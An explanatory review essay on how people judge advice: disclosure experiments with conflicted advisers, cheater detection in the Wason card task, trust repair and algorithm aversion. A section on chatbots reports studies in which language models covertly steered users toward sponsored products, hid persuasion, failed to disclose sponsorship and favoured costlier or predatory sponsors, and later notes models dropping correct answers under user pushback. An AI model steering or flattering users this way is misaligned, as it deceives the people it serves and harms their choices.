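| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adviser's private estimate** | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| **Adviser's suggestion** | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| **Estimator's estimate** | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| **Size of estimator's error** | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
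| **Estimator's earnings** | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more and left estimators less accurate. Estimators also earned less, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The advisers who gained from high estimates privately estimated the jars' value slightly higher than the other advisers did. That may be chance, or some may have begun to believe their own exaggerations.

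The jars in the experiment held $18.16 on average, so the average estimate after disclosure was almost exactly right, although individual estimates missed by more. People tended to undervalue the jars, so exaggerated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth.

A second experiment in Cain's dissertation avoids this problem. In it, 261 people estimated or advised on the sale prices of four houses, about which they had detailed information. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers copied out the disclosure by hand. Advisers who gained from high estimates inflated their suggestions by an average of $31,351 over their private estimates when the estimator didn't know about the incentive, and by $51,562 when the estimator did. Estimators took off $11,216 without disclosure and $25,609 with it. Disclosure therefore led them to remove about half of the exaggeration instead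 of about a third, but the exaggeration grew so much that roughly $26,000 of it remained, compared with $20,000 without disclosure. Estimators' earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house.

Cain suggests that the advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount their advice, or because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore later studied both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

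Listeners also fail to discount enough when no adviser can react to the disclosure. Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to guess too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

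These results may exaggerate the harm, because students who advise anonymous strangers have little reputation to protect. But in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a similar coin-jar experiment in which advisers did have a reputation to protect, and they conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse. They add that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

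Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. If so, disclosure may be least useful when the speaker is sincere. A patient who learns who paid for the nurse's course may look for signs of dishonesty, find none, and decide that the payment doesn't matter.

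### Chatbots that steer their users

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with hypothetical purchases. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to steer people subtly towards one of two products without lying, and 39% of participants didn't notice the steering. The researchers estimate that about 36% would have chosen differently if the chatbot had steered them the other way. The effect was weaker, but still present, among people who noticed.

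In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot that worked product advertisements into its answers for some of them. One participant "felt like it was just giving suggestions". Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without any. About half of those shown a small "Sponsored" link overlooked it, and very few clicked on it. More of them asked the chatbot itself about the advertisements, as they might ask a person, but that is a poor check on a source whose operator controls what it says.

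In the largest of these experiments, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose a book. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so readers choosing by chance would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that actually were promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

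| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| **Search engine listed them first** | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| **Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions** | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| **Chatbot tried to persuade** | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| **Chatbot tried to persuade, with a label and a warning** | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| **Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it** | 40.7% | 9.5% |

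Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made a significant difference only when the chatbot had instructions to persuade. Even then, just 22.3% of users reported any bias. Those who did usually named the right books, so the hard part was becoming suspicious at all.

The chatbots rarely made claims that were plainly false, though they often added praise that users couldn't verify. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats about the other books or described them without enthusiasm. The researchers didn't control which tactics the chatbot used, so this is only a correlation. Someone who checked each statement for accuracy would not have noticed that the chatbot was playing down the other books.

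The small drop after the label and warning could be due to chance. At the end, the researchers explained the whole experiment and let participants reconsider whether to keep their book or take a dollar. The share who kept the book fell by about five points in the group that had seen the label, as it did in the other two persuasion groups. Those who had seen the label had evidently learned something new from the explanation. The researchers suggest that people saw that a book was sponsored without realising that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion. That would fit the much larger effect of disclosing a political chatbot's aim and instructions.

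Some participants may have read the label and wanted the book anyway. This would have been reasonable, since the sponsored books were no worse than the others, and before the explanation people in every group were about equally willing to give up their book for a dollar. The experiment shows that a hidden interest can change what people choose, but not that the change leaves them worse off.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) told 23 language models that their company earned a commission from certain airlines, and asked but did not require them to favour those airlines. A user then wanted a flight, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Eighteen models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it more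 often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

A model that did relatively well on one test could do badly on another. In one test, Claude 4.5 Opus failed 98% of the time to disclose that a recommendation was sponsored. When the sponsor was a predatory lender, GPT-5.1 recommended it 71% of the time to users with a relevant question. Newer models have replaced these and may behave differently.

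Users can partly defend themselves without detecting the sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of this work and tested additions to a user's request. The most effective addition cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A comparison table shows the price of the cheaper flight, so the user no longer has to rely on the recommendation. It should help less when the options differ in ways that are hard to tabulate, or when the model leaves an option out.

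### What OpenAI says about advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and had expanded the test to several other countries, including the United Kingdom and Japan, by August. OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It says that it always labels ads as sponsored and separates them visually from the answer. It chooses ads by matching advertisers to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads. The February announcement limits the test to adults on the Free and Go plans and rules out ads near topics such as health and politics. Advertisers don't see users' conversations.

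If the promise holds, these advertisements are closer to the book experiment's neutral placements than to its persuasive chatbots, and should have much less influence. But a user can't confirm the promise by reading an answer, and the company making it sells the advertisements. OpenAI also reported in March that the test had not affected "consumer trust metrics". That is weak evidence of independence, because participants in Tang and colleagues' study gave higher ratings to answers with hidden advertisements.

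Separating advertisements from answers does not prevent all hidden commercial influence. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that such influence can change a model's emphasis and framing without producing anything to label. Sellers can also reword product descriptions so that shopping agents choose their products more often. The hidden interest is then the seller's, and the company that runs the chatbot may not know about it either.

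### What a listener would need to know

A good label can tell a listener who is behind a message and what they want her to do. The experiments on disclosure suggest that she also needs to know how much the interest changes the message, because otherwise she can only guess how much to discount it. Cain expects disclosure to help patients and home buyers less than people such as institutional investors, who have enough experience with conflicted advisers to make that adjustment.

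A listener can't tell from a single answer how far a sponsor has shifted it, because she never sees the answer she would have received without the sponsor. Someone who can question the source many times, with and without a sponsor, can measure the difference. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsored airlines at random in each trial, so a model's tendency to recommend particular airlines couldn't explain the results.

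Operators could publish their instructions to the chatbot, but they may have a commercial reason not to. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* therefore suggests that independent auditors examine both the instructions and the chatbot's behaviour, or that regulators require companies to keep recommendations separate from commercial aims. Examining only the instructions would miss sellers who tailor their product descriptions and any slant the model acquired in training. Werner and colleagues warn that auditing a chatbot is harder than auditing a fixed ranking, because the same question can produce different answers.

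Published test results could give ordinary users some of the experience institutional investors have. A traveller who reads that an assistant recommends the sponsored flight 83% of the time, even when it costs nearly twice as much, can judge its advice much better than one who sees only the word "Sponsored". Auditors would have to repeat the tests often, because an operator can change the assistant's instructions at any time.

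## Whether cheater detection responds to innocent errors

People also have to guard against exploitation in dealings that involve no message, such as sharing food or lending tools. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argue that people evolved a specialised ability to spot cheats in such exchanges. In their experiments, people were much worse at finding broken rules when the rule-breaker had made an honest mistake. If people judge informants with the same ability, they may overlook a source that errs without a motive.

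### The four-card task

Most of the evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Participants see one side of each of four cards and are given a rule of the form "if P, then Q". They then say which cards they must turn over to find out whether any card breaks the rule.

In an abstract version, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with an A has a 2 on the back. In a version by Cosmides, each card represents a man from an imaginary tribe and shows what he is eating on one side and whether he has a tattoo on the other. The rule is that a man who eats cassava root, which the tribe values as an aphrodisiac, must have a tattoo on his face.

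| Card | Abstract version | Tribal version | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | A: the number on the back might not be 2 | Eating cassava root: he might have no tattoo | Yes |
| **Not P** | B: the rule doesn't cover cards with a B | Eating molo nuts: the rule doesn't cover nuts | No |
| **Q** | 2: the card obeys the rule whatever the letter is | Tattoo: he may eat what he likes | No |
| **Not Q** | 5: the letter on the back might be an A | No tattoo: he might be eating cassava root | Yes |

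The solution is the same in both versions, but people find the tribal one much easier. Cosmides and Tooby (2008), in *Can a General Deontic Logic Capture the Facts of Human Moral Reasoning?*, report that 5% to 30% of people choose the right two cards when a rule merely describes something, compared with 65% to 80% when the rule governs an exchange and breaking it means cheating. On descriptive rules, most people choose P alone or P and Q. A semester-long logic course didn't help, and Wason found that even some logicians answered wrongly at first. Familiarity doesn't explain the difference, because people do badly on rules about their own breakfasts and well on tribal customs they have never heard of.

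### Cheats and honest mistakes

Cosmides and Tooby use the term *social contract* for a rule that anyone who takes a certain benefit must meet a certain requirement. They define a cheat as someone who takes the benefit without meeting the requirement, and does so on purpose.

The last condition follows from their evolutionary argument. Exchange can't last if some people keep taking and never give, so cooperators need to know whom to avoid. A neighbour who forgets to return a ladder causes the same inconvenience as one who never meant to return it, but is a better person to lend to next time. Detecting cheats therefore means identifying people who are disposed to cheat, and an accident reveals little about someone's disposition. Models from evolutionary game theory support this, since cooperators in them do better when they can overlook chance failures and so keep good partners.

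Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, tested whether people look specifically for cheats or for any broken rule. In their main experiment, each participant imagined supervising four volunteers who assign pupils to schools. Grover High is excellent because the residents of Grover City pay high taxes for it, while the residents of Hanover are just as prosperous but have refused to pay for better schools. The rule is that a pupil must live in Grover City to go to Grover High. To check for violations, participants needed to turn over the cards of the pupil assigned to Grover High and the pupil who lives in Hanover.

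The researchers kept the rule constant and varied three things about the volunteers:

- **Benefit:** they either had children about to start high school or had no children in school.
- **Intention:** the participant had either overheard that some of them meant to break the rule, or believed they were honest but might have made innocent mistakes.
- **Opportunity:** they either could see whose documents they were handling, or saw only code numbers.

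| Benefit | Intention | Opportunity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 64% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 46% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 44% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 41% |
| No | Yes | No | 28% |
| Yes | No | No | 26% |
| No | No | Yes | 23% |
| No | No | No | 26% |

Removing any one of the three lowered the score by about 20 percentage points, and removing a second lowered it by about another 20. Removing the third made no further difference. The first group had 77 participants, and the others had 39 each. A single percentage from a group of 39 has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any one comparison.

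People are worse at finding honest mistakes than at finding cheats, but they do find some. Cosmides and colleagues' conclusion that cheater detection does not respond to accidental violations at all therefore seems too strong. When a volunteer might have benefited from an innocent mistake, 41% of participants found the right cards. In an earlier experiment with a similar school rule, 27% did so when the volunteers were absent-minded old ladies with nothing to gain. When the researchers removed the exchange from that story, leaving only a bureaucratic rule, the figure was 10%.

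### Accidents that put someone in danger

People also do well on *precautionary rules*, which require a safety measure before a dangerous activity, such as wearing a gas mask when working with toxic gases. Cosmides and colleagues gave students a tribal rule that anyone taking out the garbage must tie a piece of volcanic rock round one ankle. 44% answered correctly when the rule was simply a law made by the elders, compared with 72% when the story said that spirits attack people who take out the garbage and that the rock makes the wearer invisible to them.

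*Domains of deontic reasoning* (Fiddick, 2004) reports that people systematically distinguish precautions from social contracts. According to Cosmides and colleagues, Fiddick found that people spot violations of precautionary rules just as well when the violations are accidental. Someone who forgets a gas mask is in as much danger as someone who refuses to wear one. People were worse at spotting accidental violations of social contracts. But in Fiddick's experiment, the people who might have broken the contract by mistake also could not have obtained the benefit, which may have caused the drop. The school experiment was designed to separate the effect of a violation being accidental from the effect of the violator getting no benefit.

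Cosmides and Tooby infer that the mind has one specialised system for exchanges and another for hazards. They also cite evidence that brain damage can impair reasoning about exchanges while leaving reasoning about precautions intact.

### Whether people are reasoning about cheats at all

Dan Sperber, who later helped develop the account of epistemic vigilance, is one of the main critics of these experiments. In 1995, he, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued that people solve the card task mostly by understanding it, with little further reasoning. They drew on *relevance theory*, which holds that people interpret what they hear by looking for the meaning that makes it worth their attention. In their account, participants get a sense of which cards matter while reading the story and the rule, and choose those.

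If this is right, researchers should be able to make the task easy without mentioning an exchange, as long as the combination that breaks the rule is easy to picture and worth knowing about, and the rule sounds natural in its context. In *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, Sperber and Girotto (2002) describe a prince who boasts that his country has no serious economic problems and that everyone of working age has a job. Asked to check the claim about jobs against four citizens, 70% of participants chose the right cards. An unemployed person is easy to imagine and would embarrass the prince. When the prince said instead that everyone over 65 is without a job, only 25% chose correctly, since few people think of working pensioners as a category.

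Changing what is relevant can also make an easy rule hard to check. In *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001) used a rule that travellers to East Africa must have a cholera vaccination. When the rule was in force, 62% of participants picked the cards that could reveal an unvaccinated traveller. When participants were told that the rule had lapsed and were asked whether misinformed clients had obeyed it anyway, only 15% picked those cards, and 71% picked the cards that could reveal an unnecessary vaccination.

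Laurence Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby replied in 2000 that a well-designed mind should use its most specialised system on any problem that activates it, so cheater detection should override general comprehension. Sperber and Girotto answer that it can't, because participants have to understand the story before they can know it involves an exchange. By then they may already have what feels like an answer.

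Their other main objection concerns the questions in earlier experiments. Cosmides had found that people look for cheats even when logic requires different cards. In one story, a chief called Big Kiku tells four men that if he gives them cassava root, they must get a tattoo. Strictly, only a man with root and no tattoo breaks this rule, but 75% of participants looked for a man with a tattoo and no root, whom Big Kiku would have cheated. However, the story had asked outright whether Big Kiku got away with cheating anyone. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, suggest that participants were answering that question, which only requires sorting cards into a category.

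Sperber and Girotto tested how hard it is to pick out cases that might fit a category. One group looked for orders that might involve cheating, which the story defined as items paid for but not received. Another looked for gliders, and a third for "Wason's selection", a made-up category of food that isn't Italian. The share of correct answers was 68% for cheating, 73% for gliders and 91% for the made-up category. In a second experiment, about trading potatoes for corn, people looked for cheats when asked about cheats and for honest exchanges when asked about exchanges. Sperber and Girotto conclude that the card task can't test the cheater-detection hypothesis, not that the hypothesis is false. They raise the same objection to studies of people with brain damage that use the task.

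The school experiment came later and avoids part of this objection. The question in all eight versions was only whether anyone had broken the rule, and none mentioned cheating. (In the earlier experiment with the absent-minded ladies, the question was about cheating only in the version with selfish mothers, which had the highest score.) Cosmides and colleagues add that the rule meant the same thing in every version, so a theory about how people interpret the rule can't explain why the scores differed. They also argue that a violation would be most informative when volunteers cheat despite the code numbers, because it would show that the safeguard had failed, yet participants did worse in that version.

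But relevance depends on the whole story, not just the rule, and the stories differed. A selfish mother would move her child from Hanover into the better school, which is exactly what the rule forbids. An absent-minded volunteer might as easily put a child from Grover City into Hanover High, which would be a mistake but wouldn't break the rule. A participant who wanted to find every mistake might therefore turn over extra cards and get a lower score for searching more widely. We can't tell from the percentages in the table whether participants did this or failed to search. The same explanation would fit the results for precautions, since forgetting a gas mask is dangerous and putting one on needlessly isn't.

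### The form of the rule and the consequences of breaking it

The philosopher Jerry Fodor offers a different explanation in *Why we are so good at catching cheaters* (2000). A rule about letters and numbers is a claim that two things go together, and people have to test the whole claim. A rule about what people must do instead requires Q of anyone to whom P applies. People who read the tribal rule as a demand for tattoos will naturally check a man without one, but the abstract rule gives them no similar reason to check the card with a 5. On this view, the two versions differ in their logical problem as well as their subject, so comparing them provides no evidence of a special ability to detect cheats.

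People don't do well on every rule that imposes a requirement, although Fodor's explanation implies that they should. When the tribal elders' law about wearing a red rock applied to going out at night, which students enjoy, 80% of participants answered correctly. Only 52% did when it applied to staying at home, although the two rules have the same form. In *When Falsification Strikes*, Cosmides and Tooby (2008) accuse Fodor of basing his argument on factual errors. The difference in form may still explain part of the gap between abstract and social rules, but it can't explain why the same school rule produced scores from 23% to 64%.

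Other psychologists, including Ken Manktelow and David Over, explain the results by *utilities*, the gains and losses that people attach to outcomes. They argue that people turn over the cards that might reveal something important. A man without a tattoo who eats cassava root has taken something he wasn't entitled to, while nobody gains or loses if a card has an A on one side and a 5 on the other.

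Cosmides and colleagues reply that a misassigned pupil gets an undeserved place, at the taxpayers' expense, whether the volunteer cheated or made a mistake. If people were looking for losses, the volunteer's intention shouldn't have mattered. The critics also can't say that people ignore accidents in general, because people notice accidental violations of precautionary rules.

This is a good reply to an account based only on the immediate loss, but a weaker one if people also consider what may happen next. Someone who cheats on purpose will probably do it again, and code numbers make a selfish violation less likely to succeed, whereas forgetting a gas mask may lead to injury at once. A general ability to judge what is worth finding out would then produce much the same pattern as two specialised systems. The results are therefore better evidence that intention matters than that a separate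 mechanism evolved to detect it.

### From cheats to informants

Communication resembles an exchange in some ways. Sperber and colleagues point out that both sides invest effort and expect something in return. The listener expects true and relevant information, and the speaker expects to influence the listener. A speaker who does so without trying to tell the truth could count as a kind of cheat.

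If people do judge informants this way, the woman asking about a painkiller should be most alert with the stallholder, who knows the right answer and profits from the wrong one, and less alert with the neighbour who muddled two drugs. A chatbot that hallucinates would resemble the honest volunteers with no children in school. A chatbot with a hidden sponsor would seem to resemble them too, because she could see neither the benefit nor the intention. The wrong answer would be equally dangerous in each case. The hypothesis predicts only this order, and the 64% and 23% in the school experiment are not estimates of how often people catch lies and errors.

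The card task doesn't measure whether people believe a message. Someone who picks the wrong cards may still be quite sure that the old ladies have made mistakes. Participants also know which rule matters, and they read that somebody may have broken it before they choose which cards to check. A listener has to become suspicious without such help, and then decide how much to believe.

Sperber and colleagues suggest that children's early vigilance draws on abilities for choosing partners to cooperate with. But choosing a partner involves more than avoiding cheats, since a loyal hunting companion who always loses the trail is also a poor choice. So even if vigilance towards informants grew out of partner choice, it could still respond to honest incompetence.

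In experiments on advice and persuasion, paying the adviser or announcing an aim to persuade makes people believe a message less, which fits the idea that people respond to signs of cheating. But Oktar and colleagues' model of advice predicts the effect of payment without any special mechanism for detecting cheats. The card experiment closest to checking a speaker's word is the story of the prince, and its result is ambiguous. Sperber and Girotto attribute the difference in scores to how easily people can picture an exception. But the prince also had a reason to hide unemployment and no obvious reason to hide working pensioners, so participants may have searched harder because he had a stake.

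Young children prefer informants who have been accurate. This is evidence that vigilance doesn't respond only to cheats, because an adult who misnames a familiar object gains nothing by it. But the children can notice the error because they already know the right name. The woman doesn't know the right answer about the painkiller, so she has to suspect a mistake before she can find one.

Fiddick's results suggest that people look for dangerous lapses whether or not anybody intended them. Taking the wrong painkiller is a hazard, so if this carries over to advice, she may be more inclined to check what the neighbour says about mixing drugs than what he says about who invented aspirin, though he has no motive to mislead her about either.

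## How trust changes after an unintended error

A listener who has caught a source in an error has to work out why it happened before she can decide whether to ask that source again. Psychologists who study damaged trust distinguish two explanations. A *competence violation* is a failure that people put down to a lack of skill or knowledge, as when the neighbour muddled two drugs. An *integrity violation* is one they put down to a lack of principles, as when the stallholder lied to make a sale.

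### Why one lie counts for more than one mistake

In 1979, the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed that people draw different conclusions from failures of skill and failures of honesty. As Kim, Ferrin and colleagues explain in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), people assume that a skilled person can do well or badly, depending on effort and circumstances, but that an unskilled person can only do badly. They therefore read little into one failure, but take one success at a hard task as good evidence of skill. However, they assume that a dishonest person will behave honestly when it pays or when someone is watching, while an honest person won't cheat in any situation. They therefore read little into one honest act, but take one dishonest act as good evidence of bad character.

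In an invented example, a client thinks there is a 10% chance that her accountant is unskilled and a 10% chance that he is dishonest. Skilled accountants make a serious mistake in 10% of tax returns and unskilled ones in 30%. Honest accountants falsify 0.1% of returns and dishonest ones 10%. The table shows what she should believe after one bad return, and after ten good returns follow it.

| | At first | After one bad return | After ten good returns |
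|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance he is unskilled, if he made a mistake** | 10% | 25% | 3% |
| **Chance he is dishonest, if he falsified it** | 10% | 92% | 80% |

A falsified return is stronger evidence of dishonesty than a mistake is of incompetence, because skilled accountants make mistakes but honest accountants almost never falsify returns. Good returns do little to clear an accountant of dishonesty, because dishonest accountants mostly file honest returns too.

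### Apologies and denials

Kim and colleagues tested how people regain trust after each kind of violation. In their first experiment, 200 business students played a manager hiring a tax accountant and watched a video of an applicant's interview. The interviewer said that the applicant's former colleagues had accused her of filing a return that understated a client's income. In one version they blamed her poor knowledge of the tax code, and in the other they said she did it on purpose. She either took responsibility, apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics. The students rated her on seven-point scales.

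| Accusation | Response | Competence | Integrity | Willingness to hire her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Poor knowledge** | Apology | 4.56 | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| **Poor knowledge** | Denial | 4.46 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| **Deliberate** | Apology | 5.74 | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| **Deliberate** | Denial | 5.62 | 4.39 | 4.45 |

In a study by Kim and colleagues, students rated an applicant accused of either poor knowledge or dishonesty. Apologizing worked better than denying the accusation when it was about knowledge, but worse when it was about honesty. The researchers argue that people accept a promise to become more competent but not a promise to become more honest. The ratings only partly support this. After the accusation of poor knowledge, the apology made almost no difference to how competent the applicant seemed, but it made her seem more honest, so the students may have given her credit for admitting the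 error.

In a pilot study, 71 other students rated the applicant just before and just after the accusation, without seeing her response. The accusation of poor knowledge lowered her competence rating from 5.64 to 2.68, and the accusation of deliberate misreporting lowered her integrity rating from 5.11 to 2.14. Both fell by about three points, although the asymmetry implies that one failure of skill should have mattered less. Perhaps the drops were similar because her colleagues had accused her of not knowing the tax code, which is more than a single mistake. The ratings differed in how they recovered. In the main experiment, her competence rating was back to about 4.5 however she responded, but her integrity rating was only 2.73 after she apologized for deliberate misreporting.

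In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling that the applicant was guilty or innocent. Among those who read that she was guilty, an applicant who had apologised for a mistake caused by poor knowledge scored 4.60 for integrity, while one who had denied it scored 2.62. Denying an honest mistake apparently made her seem about as dishonest as applicants who had misreported on purpose, who scored 2.63 after an apology and 2.72 after a denial. However, the ruling mentioned "malfeasance", which may have made even the honest mistake sound deliberate.

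*Denial outperforms apology* reports that later experiments have consistently found the same pattern. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) found that staying silent works poorly after both kinds of violation, because it neither disputes guilt nor promises improvement. But Kim and colleagues studied first impressions of a stranger, and people may judge differently when they have used a source for years.

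### Betrayal and bad luck

People may also mind a loss more when someone chose to inflict it. Economists call this *betrayal aversion* and measure it by comparing how willing people are to take a risk that depends on another person with how willing they are to take an identical risk that depends on chance.

In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) let people choose between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid $15 or $8. In the trust game, a second player decided the outcome, and received $15 for being trustworthy or $22 for leaving the gambler with $8. A second game kept these payoffs for both players but used a lottery to decide. Participants stated the lowest chance of getting $15 at which they would gamble. At 29%, the gamble is worth $10 on average. The average chance they required was 54% when a person decided, 32% when a lottery decided for both players, and 37% when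 a lottery decided and there was no second player.

These answers allow a rough estimate of how much worse people find betrayal than bad luck. Let $15 have a value of 1, $8 from an unlucky draw a value of 0, and $8 from a betrayal a value of −*b*. The certain $10 is then worth 0.32, since participants would accept a lottery with a 0.32 chance of $15 in its place. In the trust game, 0.54 − 0.46*b* must also equal 0.32, so *b* is about 0.48. Compared with getting $15, getting $8 through betrayal is therefore nearly one and a half times as bad as getting $8 through bad luck.

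Only about 30 people made this choice in each game. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) extended the experiment to 833 people in six countries, including the original participants. On average, people wanted the odds to be 15 percentage points better when a person decided. The gap ranged from 8 points in Brazil to 25 in Oman and was statistically significant in four of the six countries.

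Researchers disagree about whether betrayal aversion is real. *What you don't know won't hurt you* reports a substantial effect in an experiment designed to separate it from a general dislike of losses. But *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* reports two studies with 841 participants that found no sign of it. When people thought the chances of winning were the same, they were more willing to risk money on a person than on a lottery. The researchers suggest this is because people feel uneasy about showing distrust. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, recommend controlling for the separate uncertainty that arises when an outcome depends on other people.

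If betrayal aversion exists, it seems not to extend to machines. *Till Tech Do Us Part* describes an experimental financial market in which human and algorithmic advisers posed the same risk of betrayal. Betrayal aversion made participants less willing to delegate to the human and cut their later earnings by 20%, but the researchers found none towards the algorithm.

People can evidently expect a machine to act selfishly without finding it especially painful when it does. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), 73% of participants trusted the other player when a human made that player's decision, but only 62% did when ChatGPT made it. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026), which seems to describe the same experiments, reports that participants expected the algorithm to be self-serving.

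### Why people give up on algorithms

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people forgave a statistical model less readily than a person, even if a machine's errors don't feel like betrayals. In their first study, 361 people predicted how business students ranked in their class, as a percentile. Participants then chose whether to bet on their own next ten predictions or the model's. Before choosing, some had seen how accurate 15 earlier predictions were. *An example data analysis* reproduces the results from the original data and gives the number who bet on the model.

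| Predictions participants had seen | Bet on the model |
|---|---|
| **None** | 59 of 91 (65%) |
| **Their own** | 57 of 90 (63%) |
| **The model's** | 23 of 90 (26%) |
| **Both** | 21 of 90 (23%) |

Among participants who saw both the model's results and their own, the model's predictions were off by 23 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27. Most still chose to bet on their own predictions, even though they had seen the model do better overall. Seeing the model's results reduced confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, whereas seeing a human's results significantly reduced confidence in the human in only one. Vanity doesn't fully explain the preference, because people also abandoned the model in favour of a stranger's predictions.

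Dietvorst and colleagues found the effect again when 1,036 people predicted which US states had the most airline passengers. The model made about half as much error as the participants did. The researchers ran this large replication because some of their earlier, similar studies had produced weaker results.

It was reasonable for people to lose some confidence in the model. The researchers had introduced it as a sophisticated tool built by "thoughtful analysts", so people may have been surprised that it typically missed by 23 percentiles, while they already knew their own guesses were unreliable. Betting on the worse forecaster is much harder to defend, especially for people who had seen both sets of results.

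The accountant example suggests one reason why people may forgive machines less. A mistake is weak evidence of poor skill only if skilled performers sometimes make mistakes. If people expect a good machine to be wrong once in a thousand times, as honest accountants falsify one return in a thousand, a single error counts against its competence as heavily as a falsified return counts against an accountant's honesty. People may also excuse a human who was tired or careless and expect that person to do better next time, but not do the same for a machine. Dietvorst and colleagues list both the demand for perfect forecasts and the belief that only humans learn from experience among earlier explanations of algorithm aversion, but their studies don't establish which is right.

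Studies have also found *algorithm appreciation*, a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's. Among Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who had seen no predictions, 65% bet on the model. Aversion to algorithms is therefore not fixed, at least for numerical predictions, and may appear only after people see errors. In matters of taste, such as books and jokes, people have tended to rely on friends more than on recommendation systems.

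Germann and Merkle (2023) reported that investors had no strong preference between a human and an algorithm and mostly chose based on returns. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, note that researchers now dispute whether people are reluctant to use algorithms by default. Control may also matter, since Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

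### After a hallucination

In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of language model users said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one. Some of those who lost trust had apparently not known about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example. This fits the idea that an error lowers trust most among people who didn't expect errors. The answers are self-reported, though, and people who gave up on chatbots after a bad experience may have been less likely to take part.

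*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot called Drew made an error that was then corrected by Drew itself, a web page or an expert chatbot. Participants changed their mistaken belief equally well in all three cases, but Drew kept its reputation for trustworthiness and expertise only when it corrected itself. Participants who saw Drew do so tended to regard the error as a good-faith mistake due to incomplete information, though for some of them trust did not fully recover.

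The accountant's apology barely affected how competent she seemed, but Drew's self-correction helped more. Unlike an apology, a correction includes the right answer, which is some evidence of knowledge. A language model's correction is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because many models also abandon correct answers when a user objects.

Less evidence exists on how fast trust returns, and some of it comes from studies of robots. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), participants' trust fell after a robot let them down, then rose during the rest of the session. Trust ended at 7.89 among those who heard an explanation, nearly as high as before, and at 6.21 among those who didn't. Each group had only 19 people, and the robot's failure didn't involve inventing facts.

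Trust may not keep recovering if the errors continue. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews research in which apologies, explanations and promises became less effective as a robot's failures accumulated. Trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise to do better than after simpler attempts at repair. A chatbot might lose trust in a similar way if it apologises for an invented reference, promises to check the next one and then invents that too.

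People's stated trust is also an imperfect guide to what they rely on. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a study in which a warning lowered people's general trust in AI as a source of information but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims on their reasoning.

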